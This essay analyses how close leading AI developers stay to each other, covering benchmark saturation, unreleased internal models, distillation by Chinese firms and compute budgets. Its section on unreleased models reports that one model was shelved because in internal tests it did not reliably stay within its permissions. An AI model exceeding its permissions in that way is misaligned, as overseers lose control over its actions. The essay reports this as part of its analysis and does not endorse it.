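Developers look closer together than they are when their models approach a benchmark's maximum score. Suppose the leader's odds of solving a problem are always about twice the follower's. On a benchmark of medium difficulty, the leader might solve 59% of the problems and the follower 41%, a gap of 18 percentage points. Once both have improved, the leader might solve 99% and the follower 98%, a gap of only one point, although the follower fails twice as often. Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to reach this stage within one to three years, which is why it combines many of them and keeps adding new ones. Ratings based on human votes can also understate the gap. If both models' answers are good enough for most people, the votes will be nearly even, even if one model would do better on harder work.

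An overall score also combines skills in which different companies lead. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee points out in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but trailed in software engineering, with 164 against 167. The software engineering scores may matter more in a race where AI helps to build its successors, since much of that work is programming.

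Fable 5.2 did not lead on every benchmark either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives three companies' scores on two of the benchmarks featured in Anthropic's launch.

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |

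Some of these differences last. Raman and colleagues compare each developer's rating in a category with the rating predicted from its overall strength and the category's difficulty. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the rating was either above the prediction in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Anthropic, for example, persistently did worse than predicted in English, and Cohere did better in creative writing. But developers' profiles became less specialised later in the period.

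The choice of index can change which companies appear to be in contention. Google has not led Epoch's index since December 2025, but its Gemini 4 Carbon led a competing measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, until Fable 5.2 passed it in November with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra came within three points of Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index but tied it on Epoch's.

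A lead on either index may make little difference to an employer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch gave six models, including these two, tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Release dates cause a different problem, because companies choose them. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026. In September, Astra came out two days after Fable 5.1. With several companies releasing models every few weeks, some releases will fall close together by chance, so these dates don't prove that one company was responding to another. Still, the length of a public lead is a poor guide to how long a competitor needed to catch up. At 14 points a year, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over Astra was worth more than four months of progress, but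 OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 within ten days with GPT-6.2 Astra. That model must have been nearly finished when Fable 5.2 came out, because ten days is far too short a time to develop a frontier model.

### Models that the public cannot use

The public frontier consists of the best models that developers have released, and the internal frontier consists of the best they have. The lag between two developers is the same at both frontiers only if they hold their models back for equally long:

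internal lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Suppose a follower releases a model that matches the leader's 4.4 months after the leader's release. If the leader held its model for three months before release and the follower held its own for one, the actual gap was 6.4 months. If both held their models for three months, the gap was 4.4 months.

Release delays can change which developer appears to have led, as they did with OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Epoch dates the lead from release, so its list has Google in front for 16 days that spring. If it used announcement dates for o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have led, and OpenAI would have held a continuous lead from September 2024 to November 2025, more than two months longer than GPT-4's. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch's score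 is for the version released in April, which may have differed from the model announced in December.

The public record may have shown the wrong company in the lead in spring 2026. METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI, evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated that it could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours about half the time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. METR considers its tests unreliable above 16 hours, so the true difference could be larger. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and the general public could not use a model of this class until Claude Fable 5 became available on 9 June. Epoch's index has no score for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic had been ahead since March, and OpenAI had led for about three months rather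 than six.

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. It confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received the full version. OpenAI later restricted another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing.

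With restrictions like these, a developer that trails the leader by several months on an index could still supply the strongest cyber tool that an ordinary user can get. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can often remove its safeguards. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

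OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved its planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI had therefore built a successor to Astra about seven weeks before the public could use one, and Anthropic took the public record in between. Outsiders have no score for GPT-6.1 Astra, so they can't tell whether Fable 5.2 passed OpenAI's best model or only its best released one.

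The same doubt applies to Anthropic. In early November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at the company by a factor of about 1.9. According to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that estimate was for an internal model, "Model 4", while the models Anthropic released on 9 November were variants of the earlier Model 3. The version of Model 3 that METR tested was also better at AI research than the released one. Zvi describes Models 3 and 4 as reasonably close in capability, so the hidden lead may have been small.

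In another case, a research group's system proved a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that the system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model. That was two days before Fable 5.2 launched, so the model may have been Fable 5.2.

Google has also announced a model before releasing it. Gemini 4 Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index in late October, when the public could not yet use it, as Zvi complained in *AI #192*.

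| Model | Earliest known date | When the public could use it or a successor | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 17 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 10 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026, without advanced cyber functions | 4 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November 2026 | About 7 weeks |
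| Anthropic's Model 4 | Early November 2026 | Not by early December 2026 | About 4 weeks |

These delays are minimums, because each model existed before outsiders knew of it. Even so, they are about as long as the typical public lead, which lasted seven weeks for a model and eleven for a company. The public record therefore can't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had the best internal model on a given date, only that each of them repeatedly released a model close to the best of the others.

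The United States' lead over China is more certain, because the public lag is longer. If Chinese developers released their models immediately while American developers held theirs for one to four months, a public lag of four to seven months would mean an internal lag of about five to eleven months. If Chinese developers also held models back, the internal lag would be shorter. Even less is known about how long they hold models than about how long American developers do.

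According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of its base models over time and suggested that such figures could help people follow progress. If other developers did the same, outsiders could compare models more directly, and before their release. But the developers would have to test their models on the same text, and the comparison would leave out whatever a model gains from later training, including the training that made o1 a reasoning model.

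## Do catch-up and search costs explain why AI developers are close?

On Epoch AI's index, the lead has usually passed from one American company to another within about eleven weeks, and Chinese developers have followed within months. Catch-up and rising search costs could both keep competitors this close, but similar budgets could too, and some of the closeness may be luck.

### Could luck alone keep developers this close?

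Suppose two equally skilled developers work independently, and each releases three important models a year on average, at random times. Over 2.4 years, roughly the period in which Epoch AI counted 17 new leaders, each releases an average of 7.2 models. Their release counts typically differ by the square root of the combined total of 14.4, or about 3.8 releases, which is a lag of about 15 months. With three such developers, the leader ends up about nine months ahead of second place on average.

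The real lags look shorter. Since GPT-4 lost the top score, no company has led for much more than seven months. The second-placed company can't have been further behind than that, because it or another competitor was in front when the lead began. If developers differed in skill, it would be even harder to explain why they are close. If one developer made four releases a year and another made two, each working independently, the better one would be nearly five releases ahead after 2.4 years.

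Something therefore probably keeps the companies close, but the evidence for this is weak. Two equal developers would be within one release of each other 31% of the time by luck alone. Companies also plan their releases, so the waits between releases vary less than in a Poisson process. If the waits varied half as much, the typical lag would fall from 15 months to less than eight. But some releases bring more progress than others. If the waits varied half as much and the gain from each release typically differed from the average by half, the lag would be nearly 11 months.

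Frequent changes of leader are even weaker evidence of catch-up. If two developers improved at the same steady pace and took turns releasing models, each release would take the lead even if neither developer learned anything from the other.

### Do developers improve most where they lag?

Raman and colleagues also used the LM Arena ratings to test for catch-up. They studied 106 replacements by 12 developers, each of which had replaced its best model at least four times. For each replacement, they checked whether the new model improved more in the categories where the old one had been further behind the best rival. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement.

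The comparison controls for each developer's usual rate of improvement in each category, so the result does not come from a company that always improves quickly in coding. It also controls for anything that raised or lowered improvement for all developers in the same category and quarter, such as a newly published method for training models in mathematics.

Errors in the ratings could still inflate the figure, because the old model's rating enters both sides of the comparison. Suppose a model deserves 1,300 points, but an unlucky run of votes gives it 1,290. If its successor is rated accurately, both the old model's gap to the best rival and the successor's improvement look 10 points too large. Raman and colleagues used the site's own estimates of these errors to correct the slope, which fell only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split about 116,000 votes at random into two halves and rated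 the same models on each half. This produced a false slope of about 0.10, far below 0.48, even though no model had changed.

Comparing each developer with its own average creates another false slope, even if every rating is exact. Suppose a developer's rating relative to the field changes purely by luck, rising 10 points at one release and staying the same at the next. The developer was 5 points below its average before the gain and 5 points above it before the release with no gain, so a low rating seems to have led to improvement. A fall of 10 points followed by no change gives the same pattern. With *n* releases per developer, the false slope averages about 3/(*n* + 1), which is 0.3 for the 12 developers, who made about nine releases each. Correcting for voting errors does not remove this slope, so more than half of the estimated effect could be an artefact of short records.

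The result also provides little evidence about copying. In the diffusion model, a follower learns more when the leader moves further ahead, so a stronger rival should bring more improvement. When Raman and colleagues separated the rival's strength from the developer's own weakness, only the weakness predicted improvement. The estimate for the rival's strength was −0.08, with a 95% interval from about −0.31 to 0.15. Developers may be fixing their weak spots, which are often the easiest to improve. However, the test would not detect learning from a competitor if that learning improved every category at once, and Raman and colleagues do not claim to have identified a cause.

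### How does knowledge reach competitors?

Particular cases give better evidence of copying. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that knowledge about AI leaks so readily that a leader's progress often speeds up its competitors. In their oldest example, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Knowledge also flows from followers to richer companies. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built it. DeepSeek had itself built some smaller versions of R1 from Meta's open Llama models.

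Distillation is documented in the most detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named these three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies consider distillation central to these companies' development strategy and say it shortens development and lowers training costs. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that a Chinese embassy spokesperson rejected the accusations as an attack on China's AI industry.

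The timing of one case suggests a limit to how much a developer can gain by training on data from a competitor's model. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, US agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 only five weeks after Fable 5 became public, so unless it had earlier access, it had very little time to collect and use the data. That might be enough time to improve a nearly finished model, but hardly enough to build one.

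Outside researchers have found some evidence consistent with the accusations. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to name the company behind stories and articles that other models had written. The best of them named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other developers. They usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 for GPT, which Desai and colleagues suggest may be due to distillation. But a model can pick up another's style without its ability, and any developer might collect text by Claude and GPT by accident, since the web now contains a lot of it.

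How much ability distillation transfers is in dispute, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) calls it an open empirical question. The paper points out that developers now train their best models largely by trial and error, and that copying such a model's answers works badly on long tasks because the copy does not learn to recover from its own mistakes. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) treats distillation as a way for a smaller firm to save on data and undercut a larger one. If data made up half the cost of a step and distillation removed all of it, the follower's catch-up advantage on a fixed budget would be 2, since it would still have to pay for computing power.

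American companies distil one another's models too. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's output. But the writing test shows no sign of heavy copying among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies that have led Epoch's index, because their texts are easy to tell apart. Distillation is therefore a better explanation for why Chinese developers are close to the frontier than for why these three are close to one another.

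These three may also learn from each other in ways that leave fewer traces. Arbel and Tokson mention the poaching of researchers but describe no particular case. A researcher who changes employer can tell the new one which experiments failed, information that wouldn't appear in published papers or model outputs. Outsiders can count such moves, but they can't easily measure how much research each one saves.

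A follower can also learn just from knowing that something worked. Arbel and Tokson's main example is o1, which OpenAI released while revealing little about its method. Researchers had long suspected that letting a model reason for longer would help, and o1 confirmed it, so competitors moved their effort to the same goal.

Suppose ten methods look equally promising, only one works, and a laboratory needs a month to test each. Finding the one that works by testing them in random order takes 5.5 months on average. A follower that already knows which one works needs only one month, which gives it a catch-up advantage of 5.5. If it knows only that one of the ten works, it still needs 5.5 months on average and gains no speed, but it might now fund a search it would otherwise have thought too risky.

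We can't tell from the o1 case which kind of knowledge mattered more. DeepSeek matched o1's mathematics score about four months after the preview, but the security agencies say the company had been extracting reasoning data from American models since 2024. If they are right, DeepSeek had more to work with than the knowledge that a reasoning model was possible.

### How much progress do companies keep to themselves?

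Copying would matter less if developers had few valuable secrets. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much of each model's performance came from its developer's own methods. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They attributed differences in score to training compute, progress shared by all developers, the developer's own efficiency, and factors specific to the model.

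The developer's own efficiency explained between 14% and 34% of the differences, depending on the models compared. It mattered much less at the frontier. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period studied, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last, while the score rose by 2.5 units on a scale without a maximum.

| Source of the change | Contribution to the score |
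|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference in efficiency between the two companies | +0.3 |
| Features peculiar to each model | −1.3 |

About 70% of the improvement not due to compute or the peculiarities of the two models was shared. This matters for Kokotajlo's argument, which depends on how much progress a leader makes through its own secret research. But most of the total improvement came from compute, which any company with enough money can buy.

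The estimates also imply that the leading companies were about equally efficient. OpenAI was an estimated 1.2 times as efficient as Anthropic and 1.7 times as efficient as Google. If training compute grows fivefold a year, those advantages equal about six weeks and four months of compute growth. These figures are rough because Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of the compute used for closed models, which the companies don't publish.

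The efficiency of models from the same developer varied much more. After allowing for release date, a model near the bottom of the range would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one near the top. Not all of this variation is luck, because some models specialise in particular subjects. But a company can avoid many of its failures by training several models and releasing only the best, which would also make independent developers look closer than the simple test against luck predicts.

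These results cover only the period before reasoning models became common. Mertens and colleagues left out ten early reasoning models, including o1, because their data did not include the compute a model uses while answering. When they added these models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, although it remained the largest factor. A company's own methods may therefore matter more now than they did in early 2025.

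### Would similar budgets be enough?

If compute drives most AI progress, companies with similar budgets should stay close even if they learn nothing from each other. When effort grows fivefold a year, a company that applies 1.5 times as much effort as its competitor is only about three months ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could stay within a few months of one another just by raising and spending money at similar rates.

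AI developers also depend on some of the same suppliers. Many developers use Nvidia's chips, so a better chip can speed up several competitors at about the same time. Shared improvements like this shorten the lag in months, as the wind does in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars. Google's own chips and those Amazon makes for other developers reduce this shared dependence.

Similar budgets explain less about why Chinese developers are close. If both sides' compute grows fivefold a year, a follower would need about 39% of the leader's compute to stay seven months behind without copying. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter limits on chip sales to China, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also cites a study that puts the American advantage in compute at about elevenfold if the United States closes the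 gaps in its export controls. By the same formula, an elevenfold advantage gives a lead of 18 months, the middle of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic expects in that case.

The actual lag is much shorter. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese developers' talent, the chips they obtain through gaps in the controls, and distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting competitors, but the arithmetic makes an explanation of this kind plausible. However, Huawei's share is the wrong figure for the formula because Chinese companies also use American chips. National totals are also unreliable, since American companies spend much of their compute on serving customers, and one Chinese company may have a large share of its country's supply. If Moonshot could devote 39% as much compute to research as the leading American company, its lag would need no further explanation.

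### Do diminishing returns bring developers together?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* offers an explanation that doesn't require equal budgets or deliberate copying. It compares a frontier developer that spends more on training each year with a small developer whose budget stays the same. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The frontier developer's grows 14-fold a year because it also increases its spending 3.6-fold.

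The paper measures performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With *C* as effective compute, its main formula is

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. The frontier developer gets close to this floor sooner, and its gains then become tiny while the small developer still has room to improve. The table shows two developers that each start with a budget of $1,000.

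| Years since the budgets were equal | Frontier developer's spending, as a multiple of the small developer's | Difference in loss | Small developer's time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3 | 45 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the difference in spending keeps growing. With an older estimate of how quickly loss falls, it peaks after nine or ten years. The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. Models in a fixed price range quickly caught up with the best models on a common test, but in a comparison by model size, the difference seemed to stay constant or grow.

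But the time lag grows by almost six months every year. In the tenth year, the small developer has only reached the effective compute that the frontier developer had early in the sixth. Diminishing returns can make two developers' results look alike, but they can't explain why real followers are only months behind. To stay that close, followers need budgets that keep up with the leader's, or a way to learn from the leader.

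In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which shares three authors with *Meek Models*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) accept that the argument depends on the measure of performance. They call a measure "meek" if a developer whose compute grows more slowly eventually closes the gap, and "mighty" if a gap remains. Any measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers end up close to it. A measure without a maximum is usually mighty, unless it rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself rises very slowly.

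One pair of models can fall under both headings. Suppose a task has many steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the follower makes twice as many mistakes per step as the leader.

| Mistakes per step (leader, follower) | Success on a ten-step task (leader, follower) | Longest task that succeeds half the time (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2% | 90%, 82% | 69 steps, 34 steps |
| 0.01%, 0.02% | 99.9%, 99.8% | 6,931 steps, 3,465 steps |

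The follower has almost caught up with the leader on the short task, while the difference in the length of task they can complete has grown a hundredfold. An employer that needs only short tasks would soon stop caring which model it used, but a company that wants AI to run a research project for weeks would still want the leader's.

Diminishing returns to compute would not keep competitors close on Epoch's index, even if they did so on an ordinary test with a top score of 100%. Fogelson and colleagues cite work suggesting that the underlying scale of AI capability rises by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. On such a scale, the gap between two developers stays the same if the ratio of their compute is constant, and widens if the ratio grows.

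Fogelson and colleagues also point out that gaps on a meek measure can widen for years before they shrink. If companies keep more of their discoveries secret, the small developer improves more slowly and convergence takes longer, but it still eventually happens as long as some progress is shared.

### Why the gaps alone can't identify the cause

Even a long record of who was ahead, and by how much, might not distinguish rising difficulty from copying. In the model with two developers, the chance that the gap narrows at the next breakthrough depends only on how many times faster the follower is than the leader. If each breakthrough is twice as hard as the last and nobody copies, the follower is twice as fast at one step behind, four times as fast at two and eight times as fast at three. Copying could give the follower the same advantage at each gap even if every breakthrough were equally hard,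 and the two races would then produce the same pattern of leads.

A simpler form of copying produces nearly the same pattern. The next table compares the race in which difficulty doubles to one in which all steps are equally hard and the follower is always three times as fast.

| Gap after a breakthrough | Each step twice as hard, no copying | Equal steps, follower three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
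| Level | 30% | 33% |
| One step | 46% | 44% |
| Two steps | 19% | 15% |
| Three or more | 5% | 7% |

The average gap is about one step in both races, and an observer would need a few hundred breakthroughs to tell them apart. The speed of progress doesn't reliably distinguish them either. The leader should slow down if its research is getting harder, but if developers also double their effort with each step, the leader's pace stays constant, as it does when every step is equally hard. AI developers have been increasing their spending rapidly, so steady progress doesn't show that research has stayed equally difficult.

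### What evidence would separate the causes?

The most useful comparison would be between the effort needed to find a result and the effort needed to repeat it. Each old step should take followers less effort than it took the leader if they copy, and just as much if they stay close only because the leader's next step is harder. The comparison has to include failed experiments and the cost of data. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies challenge DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million in their advisory on distillation because, they say, it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek took from American models.

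The comparison also has to allow for general progress in chips and algorithms. At the rates in *Meek Models*, the cost of a given result halves in about six months. Suppose a leader spends $100 million finding a method and a follower reproduces it six months later for $25 million. General progress would have cut the cost to about $50 million anyway, so the follower's catch-up advantage is a factor of about 2, not 4.

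Researchers could also look at what followers do after a leader's breakthrough. If developers search separately, a release by one should not change the pace or direction of the others. The rush of reasoning models after o1 suggests that a release does have this effect, although some of those developers must have started before o1 came out, since DeepSeek released its first preview only ten weeks later.

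With figures for each company's research compute, we could test whether AI developers are close because their budgets are similar. If budgets alone determine how far behind companies are, and compute grows fivefold a year, a company with a third of the leader's compute should be about eight months behind. A company that consistently stayed closer than this would have to be more efficient or be learning from others.

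Attempts to block distillation may provide another test. In September 2026 the security agencies advised American companies to send suspected distillers to weaker models or alter the answers they receive. If companies do this successfully and distillation matters as much as the agencies believe, Chinese developers should fall further behind, while the lags between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should hardly change. If China's supply of chips also changed, the result would be harder to interpret. Researchers could partly allow for that by comparing Chinese developers that had similar chips but relied on distillation to different degrees. The comparison would also give some direct evidence of how much followers copy, which Gan could only infer from an assumed catch-up time.
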